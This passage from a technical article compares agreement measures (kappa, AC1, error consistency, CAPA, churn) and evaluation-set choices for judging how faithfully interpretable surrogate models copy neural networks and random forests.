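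Kappa and the Matthews correlation can still rank useful surrogates differently. Suppose another surrogate marks 50 payments, 17 of which the network also marks. Its kappa and Matthews correlation are both 0.31, while A has a lower kappa (0.29) but a higher Matthews correlation (0.35). Neither ranking is wrong. The agreement table shows that the second surrogate finds more of the network's fraud labels than A does (34% compared with 20%), but its marks match the network's less often (34% compared with 67%).

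### PABAK and AC1 reward a constant surrogate

PABAK, short for prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is one of two other coefficients designed to avoid the drop in kappa when labels are skewed. It assumes 50% chance agreement for any two-label table, so the formula reduces to 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the agreement rate. According to Delgado and Tibau, its proposers meant it to be used together with kappa. On its own, it contains no more information than the agreement rate and ranks surrogates in the same order.

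Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's form but calculates chance agreement differently. For two labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the two raters' average share of positive labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general formula for more labels, which adds up π(1 − π) for every label and divides by the number of labels minus one. Here π is the average share of each label. Chance agreement is never more than 0.5, so it can't approach 1 when one label dominates.

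As Vach and Gerke explain, this formula assumes that each rater is certain about some cases and flips a fair coin for the others. Agreement by chance happens only where at least one rater flips a coin. Nobody can observe which cases those are, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the ratings are split, because an even split may be a sign of guessing. If raters call 95% of patients healthy, the formula gives a low estimate of guessing and therefore of agreement by chance.

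Applied to the four surrogates, the measures give:

| Surrogate | Agreement rate | Kappa | Matthews correlation | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (constant) | 95.0% | 0 | undefined | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A | 95.5% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| B | 97.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| D | 95.5% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

AC1 scores the constant surrogate higher than D, which copies 96% of its network's fraud labels. PABAK ranks C just behind A and D. On the table of AI shopping recommendations, AC1 is 0.95, about the same as the uncorrected agreement rate.

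Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on what produces the agreement. Two doctors who both find 950 of 1,000 people healthy have examined those people, so their agreement may reflect real skill, and a kappa near zero can seem unfair to them. But a surrogate can reach the same agreement while ignoring its input. Kappa's sensitivity to skewed labels, which its critics count as a fault, is an advantage for judging surrogates because it gives C a score of 0.

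Vach and Gerke don't recommend AC1 as a replacement for kappa, even with human raters. They show that AC1 can be close to 1 when two raters' decisions are unrelated, and high when agreement is the lowest their label frequencies allow. For example, two raters who each give 90% positive ratings must agree on at least 80% of cases, and at that minimum AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. AC1's chance term also equals the disagreement expected between two independent raters with the same label frequencies, which Vach and Gerke find a counterintuitive baseline for agreement.

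AC1 is nevertheless popular in medicine. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked patients' reports after tonsil surgery in Norway, relied on AC1 and the observed agreement wherever AC1 and kappa differed. An analyst who applied that rule to the fraud network would conclude that the constant surrogate is an excellent copy. The R package irrCAC calculates kappa, AC1 and several other coefficients from one agreement table, so readers can check any of them if the table is published.

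### What counts as a high kappa?

Many papers translate kappa into words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

On this scale, A's agreement with its network is "fair", B's is "substantial" and D's is "almost perfect". But *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, although they recommended them as a useful guideline. Other authors use different boundaries. *An Interpretable Hybrid SFNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Site Bone Fracture Detection* calls any kappa below 0.40 "poor", which would include A's.

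*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a more useful answer, that the required value depends on how people will use the assessment. A kappa of 0.75 might be enough for a surrogate used to introduce new staff to a fraud system, but far too low for one that a regulator will use to decide which customers the system treats unfairly.

Landis and Koch's verbal labels are even less reliable for AC1. Vach and Gerke criticise *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, for applying Landis and Koch's scale to AC1. The Norwegian tonsil study also applied the scale to AC1. On that scale, the constant surrogate's AC1 of 0.95 would be "almost perfect" agreement.

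### Requiring a kappa of at least 0.8

Some researchers set a minimum for kappa in advance. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of three large networks, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. Each network takes a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without being trained on that table.

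For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the proposed rule is a weighted vote. At one late layer, the network gives each labelled row an attention weight, which determines how much the row influences the prediction for a new row. The rule adds up these weights for each label and picks the label with the largest total. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representations of the labelled rows in each class, then gives a new row the label of the class with the nearest average. Both rules take their inputs from inside the network, so a person couldn't apply them by hand as they could a small decision tree.

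Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

1. The rule's probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
3. Its labels agree with the network's at a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data.
4. It survives an experiment that keeps only the parts of the network that the rule names.

Kappa suits this study because the 49 data sets have different numbers of labels, so the same agreement rate can reflect different amounts of agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0.8 requires an agreement rate of 0.8 + 0.2p_e, where p_e is the agreement expected by chance. That is 82% when both models use ten labels equally often, 90% with two equally common labels, and 98.1% when both models give one of two labels to 95% of inputs. Surrogate B would fall short of 0.8, although it agrees with its network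 on 97.5% of payments.

A rule can pass on kappa and still perform clearly worse than the network, so the accuracy criterion is also needed. By the limits derived earlier, only agreement of at least 97% guarantees that a rule meets the three-point accuracy criterion.

The vote met all the criteria for TabPFNv2 on 40 of the 49 data sets, and the nearest-average rule met them for TabICLv2 on 43. Biloš and colleagues call the cut-offs conventional. When they varied the correlation and accuracy cut-offs together, the counts changed by only a few data sets.

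One experiment on TabPFNv2 replaced the attention weights at the layer the vote uses with equal weights for all rows. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what the network would achieve by always giving the most common label. The weights are therefore necessary for the network's predictions, which comparing labels can't establish. How well each rule worked also depended on the network. The nearest-average rule was 33 points less accurate than TabPFNv2 when applied to that network's representations, and the vote was 40 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

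For Mitra, the vote correlated with the network's probabilities at 0.89, but it was 4.5 points less accurate than the network, so it failed the second criterion. The average accuracy gap was larger for TabPFNv2, at 5.0 points. Large losses on a few data sets could produce that average while the rule still passed on 40 of them. The correlation for TabPFNv2 fell as the number of labels rose, from an average of 0.93 with two labels to 0.80 with ten, so the failures are most likely to be on tasks with many labels.

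## How much would a model trained without the network agree with it?

Suppose two teams, working separately, each train a model to detect fraudulent payments, on data where half the payments are fraudulent. Each model is right on 95% of new payments, makes both kinds of mistake equally often, and makes its mistakes independently of the other model's. The two models agree on 90.5% of payments, because both are usually right, and Cohen's kappa is 0.81. This kappa counts as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale and would pass the cut-off that Biloš and colleagues set for a faithful rule, although neither model is a copy of the other.

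Kappa is this high because its baseline assumes the two models' labels are unrelated. Two models that have learned the same task give related labels, since both have learned to predict the true labels. To judge whether a surrogate copies a particular network, an analyst also needs to know how often it would agree with the network just by being good at the task.

### Agreement when errors are unrelated

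As before, *a* is the network's accuracy and *b* the surrogate's. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the surrogate is no more likely to be wrong on inputs that the network gets wrong than on any others. Both models are then right on a share ab of the inputs and both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b). With two classes, models that are both wrong give the same label, so the expected agreement is

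E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For the two fraud models, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. The value depends heavily on accuracy. Two models would agree on 50% of inputs if each is right half the time, 82% if each is 90% accurate, and 98% if each is 99% accurate.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared image-recognition networks with people, and wanted a measure that two models could not raise just by both being accurate. Their measure, error consistency, puts E into kappa's formula:

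k = (C − E) / (1 − E)

Here C is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. With two classes, C equals the agreement rate F. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa calculated on right and wrong answers instead of labels. It is 1 when the two models are wrong on exactly the same inputs, 0 when their errors overlap as much as unrelated errors would, and negative when they overlap less.

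Craven and Shavlik published their TREPAN results long before this measure existed, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

| Data set | Agreement expected from unrelated errors | TREPAN agreement rate | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.9% | 94.1% | 0.79 |
| Voting | 84.4% | 95.9% | 0.74 |
| Protein coding | 86.5% | 92.4% | 0.44 |
| Promoters | 80.5% | 85.7% | 0.27 |

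The results are approximate because the calculation uses accuracies averaged over several test sets, and a product of averages is not exactly the average of the products.

The promoter tree's 85.7% agreement with the network looks like much weaker evidence of faithful copying once accuracy is considered, because two models this accurate would agree on about 80.5% of the sequences even if their errors were unrelated. Kappa would be about 0.71 if both models used the two labels equally often, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from both models being right.

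The tree did copy something from the network, though. The network misclassified about 44 of the 468 sequences and the tree about 58. If these errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on five or six of the same sequences, but they were both wrong on about 18, which is too many to be luck.

The protein-coding tree's agreement rate is less than two points below the heart-disease tree's, but its error consistency is little more than half as high. Both protein-coding models were over 91% accurate, so they would have agreed often anyway.

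Geirhos and colleagues warn that error consistency, like kappa, becomes unstable when the expected agreement is high. If a network gets 10 of 1,000 test inputs wrong and its surrogate gets 20 wrong, k is 0.53 when they share 8 errors and 0.32 when they share 5. Geirhos and colleagues simulated many pairs of independent models on the same number of test inputs to see which values of k could arise by chance. An analyst with a very accurate network should do the same before interpreting k.

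### Three or more classes

Error consistency is less useful with more than two classes, because two wrong models can then disagree. Suppose two models misdiagnose the same half of the patients but never give the same patient the same wrong diagnosis. C is 1 and E is 0.5, so error consistency is 1, although the models agree on only 50% of patients.

Error consistency doesn't depend on whether two models give the same wrong answer, and this can affect real comparisons. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. There were 16 possible answers, and the shape counted as correct. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, and ResNet-50, a standard network, had an error consistency of 0.711. Each gave the correct shape for only about 18% of the images. These figures imply that both were wrong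 on about 78% of the images, but not how often they gave the same wrong answer. A surrogate has to reproduce the network's wrong labels too, so judging it requires a stricter measure.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. They designed it to compare language models on multiple-choice questions, but also give a version for classifiers. In its simplest form, which uses only the predicted labels, CAPA replaces C with the agreement rate F and lowers the expected agreement. If a wrong model is equally likely to choose any of the K − 1 wrong labels, two wrong models choose the same one with probability 1/(K − 1). This gives

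E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (K − 1)

CAPA = (F − E) / (1 − E)

With two classes, this is the same as error consistency. Two tasks in Craven's thesis had more than two labels, so the formula can be applied to them:

| Task | Labels | Agreement expected from unrelated errors | TREPAN agreement rate | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 5 | 73.7% | 91.0% | 0.66 |
| Telephone faults | 3 | 47.7% | 89.3% | 0.80 |

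The telephone tree agreed with its original model slightly less often than the NETtalk tree did, but its CAPA is higher. The telephone tree and its original model were each wrong on more than a third of the cases, so they would have agreed on fewer than half if their errors had been unrelated.

The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong labels. If both models tend to choose the dominant class when they are wrong, they will agree more often by chance than the formula estimates, and CAPA will be too high. Goel and colleagues suggest that the calculation could use how often each model wrongly gives each label for tasks with fixed classes.

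The full version of CAPA uses the models' probabilities instead of their labels, and calculates how often the models would agree if each drew its label at random according to its probabilities. This makes sense for comparing language models, but can be badly misleading for surrogates. Suppose a network always gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.8, and a surrogate reproduces these probabilities exactly. The observed and expected agreement are both 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so CAPA is 0 for a perfect copy. The version based on labels avoids this problem.

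### Separately trained models share errors

Even a model trained without the network will usually make some of the same mistakes, because some inputs are hard for any model and some test examples are mislabeled. A baseline agreement rate that assumes unrelated errors is therefore too low.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image-recognition networks, none a copy of another, and found that their errors were very similar even when their designs differed. The highest error consistency was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers. On the images with conflicting shapes and textures, the average was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person.

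The error consistency of 0.793 is about the same as that between TREPAN's heart-disease tree and its network. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the image networks had 16 possible answers. But an error consistency this high doesn't prove that one model learned from the other.

Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after correcting for accuracy.

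### A label-trained model of the same form and size

A more direct way to find out how much a surrogate gained from the network is to train a second readable model without the network. If the surrogate is a decision tree with at most ten leaves, the analyst trains another tree on the true labels, using the same algorithm, leaf limit and training inputs. The analyst then measures how often each tree agrees with the network on the same held-out inputs.

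Let F be the surrogate's agreement rate and F₀ the label-trained model's. The share of the label-trained model's disagreements that the surrogate removes is

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

Suppose the surrogate agrees with the network on 94% of inputs, and a tree trained without the network agrees with it on 91%. Learning from the network's labels has then reduced the disagreements from 9% to 6% of inputs, or by a third. If the tree trained without the network also reached 94%, the surrogate's agreement rate would give no evidence that the surrogate had learned anything about the network beyond what a tree can learn from the data alone.

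Craven and Shavlik did not report how often their label-trained trees, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, agreed with the networks. That agreement could have been at most 1 − |a − b|, the upper limit derived earlier, which also holds for averages over several test sets.

| Data set | TREPAN agreement rate | Highest possible for C4.5 | Highest possible for ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 86.5% | 90.1% |
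| Voting | 95.9% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 93.8% | 92.9% |

On heart disease, TREPAN's tree agreed with the network more often than the C4.5 tree by at least 7.6 percentage points and the ID2-of-3 tree by at least 4. This is good evidence that the network's labels, the extra queries or both helped. On promoters, either of the other trees could have agreed with the network more often than TREPAN's did. The published figures also don't show which tree agreed most often on protein coding, and on voting they show only that TREPAN's tree agreed slightly more often than the ID2-of-3 tree.

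Even the actual agreement rates would not be directly comparable, because the trees differed in size and TREPAN also learned from made-up inputs, which a tree trained on the original labels can't use. To separate the effect of the network's labels from the effect of the extra data, an analyst can train a third tree on the network's labels for the original training inputs only.

### Twelve ways to copy a random forest

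*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause et al., 2026) tested 12 methods for turning a random forest of 500 trees into something readable, along with a decision tree trained on the true outcomes. One of the 12, OC-CART, is an ordinary decision tree trained on the forest's predictions. The tree trained on the true outcomes is a like-for-like baseline for OC-CART because it used the same software and settings. Each leaf of both trees had to contain at least 10% of the training examples, so neither could have more than ten leaves.

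They used 11 simulations, repeated 100 times each, and 67 public data sets with ten-fold cross-validation. For classification, they measured disagreement as the share of test inputs that a method and the forest labeled differently, which is one minus the agreement rate. They then ranked the methods on each data set.

Only three simulations and 39 of the public data sets involved classification, and only six of the 12 methods could handle it in the software they used. The three simulations were:

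- recognising digits from the seven segments of a display, where each segment had a 10% chance of being wrong
- the same task with 17 irrelevant features added
- an exclusive-or task, where the label depended on a combination of two features out of 20

OC-CART and the label-trained tree had the best average ranks for matching the forest. On the digits with irrelevant features, the label-trained tree matched the forest better than every method designed or adapted to copy it. Mairhöfer and colleagues prefer OC-CART as an explanation because it learned from the forest's predictions, although its average rank was not clearly better than the baseline's.

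Three simulations are not many, and ranks don't show how far apart the methods were. A tree with at most ten leaves also has little room to distinguish ten digits, so the two trees may have differed little. The result still shows that a readable model can match a forest as well as the forest's surrogates do without being trained on its predictions.

inTrees had the best average rank on the 39 public data sets, followed by CTree and OC-CART. inTrees takes its candidate rules from the paths in the forest's trees, but uses the true labels to choose among them and assign each one a label. The other two methods fit a tree to the forest's predictions. On average, inTrees did best on the 13 smallest data sets and OC-CART did best on the 13 largest.

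inTrees also had the best average rank for predicting the true labels, measured by an F1 score averaged over the classes. We would expect the same method to come first on both measures if much of its agreement with the forest came from both being right. But the conditions in its rules come from the forest, so inTrees is not a model trained without the forest, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

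Ranking the methods by their gain over a constant surrogate would not change these rankings, because every method copied the same forest on each data set. Kappa or error consistency could change them, since kappa also depends on the surrogate's label frequencies and error consistency on its accuracy. Mairhöfer and colleagues merged any outcome label that made up less than 20% of a data set into an "other" label, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare labels.

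The label-trained tree did worse when the forest predicted numbers. In the eight regression simulations, the label-trained tree, inTrees and two methods that pick or build a tree resembling those in the forest generally deviated most from the forest. None of these four methods learned from the forest's combined predictions. Learning from those predictions may have helped more here because two models can easily give the same label, while an exact number carries more information about the particular forest. SLIM, which divides the inputs with a small tree and fits a linear model to the forest's predictions in each leaf, matched the forest most closely on 23 of the 28 public regression data sets.

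### How often would a retrained network agree with the original?

A tree trained only on the labels shows how much agreement with the network arises without learning from it. A second network with the same design and training data gives a useful upper reference point, because it shows how much of the original's behaviour would recur in another training run.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured this on several image-recognition tasks. They trained each network ten times and counted how often two copies gave different labels, which they call churn. The table gives the agreement rate instead, and adds the expected agreement and CAPA, calculated from their figures:

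| Data set | Labels | Accuracy | Agreement between copies | Expected from unrelated errors | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 88.3% | 0.51 |
| SVHN | 10 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 76.2% | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.0% | 84.8% | 57.8% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.3% | 73.2% | 53.7% | 0.42 |

Two copies of the same network agreed on 85.7% of images in SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. TREPAN's promoter tree agreed with its network at the same rate. If a retrained promoter network also agreed with the original on about 86% of sequences, the tree would be about as close to the original as another network of the same kind. If that figure were 97%, the tree would be missing a good deal of the behaviour that stays the same when the network is retrained.

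Most of the disagreement between copies came from inputs that are hard to classify. On CIFAR-10, the copies disagreed on 2.6% of correctly classified images and 53.8% of misclassified ones, so about half of a network's mistakes were specific to one training run. A surrogate that repeats such mistakes is copying that particular network, because a model trained separately would often not make them.

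The differences come from random choices during training, such as the starting weights and the order in which the network receives the training images. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, copies disagreed on about 8% of images when these choices varied. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues held all of these choices fixed, copies trained on CPUs were identical, but copies trained on GPUs, which don't always do calculations in the same order, still disagreed on 3.7% of images.

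A sufficiently flexible surrogate can agree with the original network more often than a retrained copy does, because the surrogate learns from the original's labels and the copy doesn't. When this happens, the surrogate has captured some behavior that the original acquired by chance in its training run. That behavior would matter to an auditor investigating a network already in use, but not to someone who wants to learn about the task.

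All of these reference points depend on the test inputs. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) repeated its measurements with three splits of the data into training and test sets. On BACE, a data set of molecules, the disagreement between ordinary retrained models varied by 5.6 percentage points across these splits. Differences between training methods, measured on the same test set, varied by at most 3.9 points, and usually by much less than the improvement itself. An analyst should therefore measure the surrogate, the label-trained model and the retrained network on the same held-out inputs and compare the differences between them, instead of taking reference values from another study.

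## On which inputs, and on how many, should agreement be measured?

An agreement rate is an average over a set of inputs, so it can change when the inputs change, even if both models stay the same. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a fraud network on 99% of payments below €1,000 and on 60% of larger ones. If 10% of the evaluation payments are large, the agreement rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 95.1%. If half of them are large, it is 79.5%.

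Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, put this dependence into the definition. For them, fidelity is the probability that two models give the same label to an input drawn from a chosen distribution. The usual choices are:

| Evaluation inputs | What the agreement rate estimates |
|---|---|
| The surrogate's training inputs | How well the surrogate fitted the labels it learned from |
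| Held-out inputs from the same source | How often the models will agree on new cases like the old ones |
| Inputs generated from a distribution fitted to the data | How often they agree on artificial cases that resemble the data |
| Uniformly random inputs | The share of all possible inputs on which they agree |
| Inputs from a different population | How often they will agree if the cases change in that particular way |

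An average over any of these sets can hide a group for which the surrogate works badly. Balagopalan and colleagues found that fidelity was up to 21% lower for disadvantaged groups than for people overall.

### Training inputs and held-out inputs

Agreement on the surrogate's training inputs usually overestimates agreement on new inputs. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, measured the size of this error on 25 small public data sets. For each data set, they trained a network and fitted a decision tree to the network's labels. They estimated each leaf's fidelity as the share of its training inputs to which the network gave the leaf's label.

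On held-out inputs, the trees agreed with their networks 88.3% of the time on average. The leaf estimates were about six percentage points too high. The error was 19 points on a data set with 208 sonar records and 61 attributes, but less than one point on a data set with 306 records and four attributes, where the trees had about six nodes.

Measuring agreement on held-out inputs removes this bias if future inputs come from the same source. Ideally, neither the network nor the surrogate was trained on them. The network may have memorised its training examples, so the surrogate may agree with it at a different rate on those examples than on new ones.

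### Inputs generated from a fitted distribution

TREPAN generated extra inputs for the network to label, drawing each feature separately. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) used a more flexible distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. Features vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters can capture some relationships between them. For example, if one cluster contains older patients with high blood pressure and another contains younger patients with low blood pressure, most generated patients will have plausible combinations of age and blood pressure.

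The algorithm grows a tree in four steps:

1. Fit the mixture to the training inputs.
2. For each leaf of the current tree, generate inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to it.
3. Label these inputs with the original model and find the test that best separates the labels.
4. Split the leaf where this improves the separation most, and repeat until the tree reaches its maximum size.

Bastani and colleagues compared the result with CART, a standard tree algorithm that doesn't generate inputs. For most classification tasks, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, treating the original model's labels as correct. They computed the scores on held-out inputs and reported medians over 20 random splits of the data.

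| Data set | Records | Original model | F1 with generated inputs | F1 with CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

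The new algorithm also did better in the other six comparisons, four on regression tasks and two on controllers. For a controller that drives a simulated car up a hill, the agreement rate was 81.3%, compared with 78.6% for CART. Some of the differences are tiny, but the new algorithm won all twelve comparisons, which is fairly convincing evidence that it does better. The largest gain in the table is on the prostate data, which has only 97 records, so an ordinary tree has very few examples near its leaves.

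These experiments used generated inputs to help build the tree and real inputs to test it. This is sensible because agreement on generated inputs would partly measure how well the mixture describes the data. Testing on TREPAN's made-up telephone faults would have been misleading, because many of them did not resemble real ones.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of generated inputs grows, their tree converges to the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited generated inputs. This does not guarantee fidelity, because a small tree built that way may still be a poor copy of the network. The theorem also measures closeness on inputs from the fitted mixture, not on real cases.

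The theorem does guarantee stability. On a diabetes task, two trees extracted from the same forest had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes with 2,000 generated inputs per split, and at 67% with 20,000. The figures were 22% and 25% for an older algorithm, which generated inputs and discarded those that didn't reach the right node.

### Uniformly random inputs

A uniform sample gives every possible input the same chance of being chosen, so it estimates the share of the input space on which two models agree. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues reported this figure alongside agreement on test data in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which studied how closely outsiders could copy models offered as online services. Their copies were not meant as explanations, but the measurement is the same. They found that 10,000 uniform inputs gave stable estimates.

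| Copied model | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree for spam | 87.20% | 100.00% |
| Decision tree for a survey about steak | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Neural network, rough copy | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Neural network, best copy | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The spam copy matched the original on every uniform input but disagreed with it on about one test email in eight, probably because real emails occupy a very small part of the input space. Suppose a leaf applies only when five features are all in the lowest tenth of their range. It covers 0.1⁵ of the space, or one input in 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 uniform inputs will probably miss it. But if the features are the frequencies of particular words, most emails will have low values for all five, so the leaf may handle a large share of real email.

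For the steak survey, by contrast, the copy agreed with the original tree more often on the people surveyed than on random combinations of answers. The copying method found only some of the tree's leaves, and those leaves must have applied to a larger share of the people than of the random combinations.

Uniform inputs can therefore make a copy look much better or much worse than it is on real cases. Jagielski and colleagues found an even larger difference with images. They trained several copies of a network that recognises items of clothing, using the network's own labels but different random choices for each copy. The copies agreed on 93.4% of test images but on only 60.2% of uniformly random images, which look like noise. On adversarial examples, which are test images altered slightly to make a network fail, they agreed on 67.1%.

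The training images contain no noise, so they do little to determine how a network labels random images. Even copies trained with the same random choices, differing only through small variations in GPU calculations, agreed on just 65.7% of the random images. Someone who sorts photographs of clothes can ignore this figure, but it matters more for a loan model with six features, where an unusual combination of values may still describe a real applicant.

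The share of the dominant class, *m*, can also differ between sets of evaluation inputs. It might be 60% for real cases and 99% for random ones, so an analyst should calculate it separately for each set.

### Inputs from a different population

A surrogate can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. Fidelity also fell for the low-income areas in Eshbaugh's housing test. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this problem in small language models. They simplified part of each network and left the rest unchanged, so the result was a reduced version of the original rather than a decision tree. Among other measures, they used the agreement rate between the two versions.

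The first network learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. Friedman and colleagues simplified its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier brackets influence a prediction. They projected the vectors used to calculate the attention weights onto their four most important directions. On sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, the simplified network agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions. On sequences with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave a different answer.

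Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket with the highest weight. This version stayed faithful on new patterns but not on sequences with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. So a surrogate that is faithful on one kind of new input may not be faithful on another.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predicted the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention head at a time. An attention head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in each layer. The table shows how agreement changed for different inputs:

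| Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Java functions with deeper nesting | No noticeable fall in agreement |
| JavaScript, PHP and Go functions | Consistently lower agreement than on Java |
| Repeated names in Java, most affected head | 75% agreement |
| Repeated names in unseen languages, most affected head | As low as 61% agreement |

These figures count only the characters that the original network predicted correctly. The gaps were larger when the network had to follow an exact rule, such as closing a bracket or copying a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and standard keywords.

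Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might reduce some of these gaps. Some gaps might remain, because a simplified model may keep the features that vary most in the data and lose weaker ones that matter only for unusual inputs. Their networks were small and they simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect may differ for a decision tree that copies a whole network.

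A bank that plans to use its loan model in a new country could collect applications there and immediately compare the model with its surrogate, without waiting years to learn who repaid.

### Agreement on every possible input

The strongest possible result is complete fidelity, meaning g(x) = f(x) for every input x in the domain. Jagielski and colleagues call two such models functionally equivalent. The two models then have an agreement rate of 1 on any inputs, whether training data, test data or random inputs, so the choice of evaluation inputs does not matter.

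Sampling can't establish complete fidelity. If two models agree on all 10,000 uniform inputs in a sample, a 95% confidence interval allows disagreement on up to about 0.04% of the input space, and that 0.04% could contain many real cases.

Networks can also differ in regions so small that a sample is very unlikely to include them. Jagielski and colleagues show that a network with two layers and 3k units per layer can output zero everywhere except on a share p⁻ᵏ of its inputs, where p is the number of values each feature can take. With k = 4 and the 256 brightness values of an ordinary image, a network with 12 units per layer could output zero on all but one in 4.3 billion inputs. They also prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with full access to their weights.

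For some kinds of model, however, people can guarantee equivalence. Vidal and Schiffer's single trees for forests and the full rule lists from NN2Rules, both described earlier, are equivalent to their originals by construction, so they need no testing. A program can also check whether two decision trees are equivalent by comparing every leaf of one with every leaf of the other. The trees are equivalent unless some input can reach a pair of leaves with different labels. Two trees with 16 leaves each require only 256 comparisons.

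*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that extends these guarantees to smaller forests. It removes trees from a forest and reweights the rest without changing any prediction. The method first finds a small forest that matches the original on a limited set of inputs. An optimisation program then searches the whole input space for a disagreement between the two. If it finds one, the method adds that input to the set and looks for a new small forest. It stops when the program proves that no disagreement exists.

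This search makes the guarantee possible because it looks for the worst input, whereas a sample would only measure the average. But the result is still a forest, and even a much smaller forest may be hard to read.

Requiring agreement on inputs that will never occur can also make a copy larger than it needs to be. The same survey describes two methods from 2026 that guarantee agreement on only some inputs. Yajima and Matsui's method requires agreement only in a region that contains a chosen share of the data, such as 95%. Akkerman and colleagues' method also leaves out inputs on which the original forest has low confidence. The guarantee covers every possible input inside the chosen region, including ones that no test set contains, but the models may disagree outside it.

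### How many inputs are enough?

Surrogate A agreed with its fraud network on 955 of 1,000 payments. Another 1,000 payments from the same source would probably give a slightly different number, and a confidence interval shows how large this variation might be. The Wilson interval works well for shares close to 0 or 1. For an observed share F and n inputs, it is

(F + z²/2n ± z√(F(1 − F)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

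where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For A, this gives an interval from 94.0% to 96.6%. The constant surrogate's 95.0% is inside it, so the half-point advantage of A over C could be luck. For B, which agreed on 975 payments, the interval is 96.3% to 98.3%, which excludes 95.0%.

At an agreement rate of about 95%, an analyst needs roughly 1,800 inputs for a margin of plus or minus one percentage point, and four times as many to halve the margin. This assumes that the inputs are independent, and a thousand payments by 50 customers contain less information than a thousand payments by a thousand different customers. The margin also covers only chance variation in the sample, not the possibility that future payments will differ.

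Comparing A's interval with 95.0% is rough, because C's agreement rate comes from the same sample and would also change with new payments. McNemar's test compares two surrogates on the same inputs, using only those where exactly one surrogate matches the network, since the others don't favour either surrogate.

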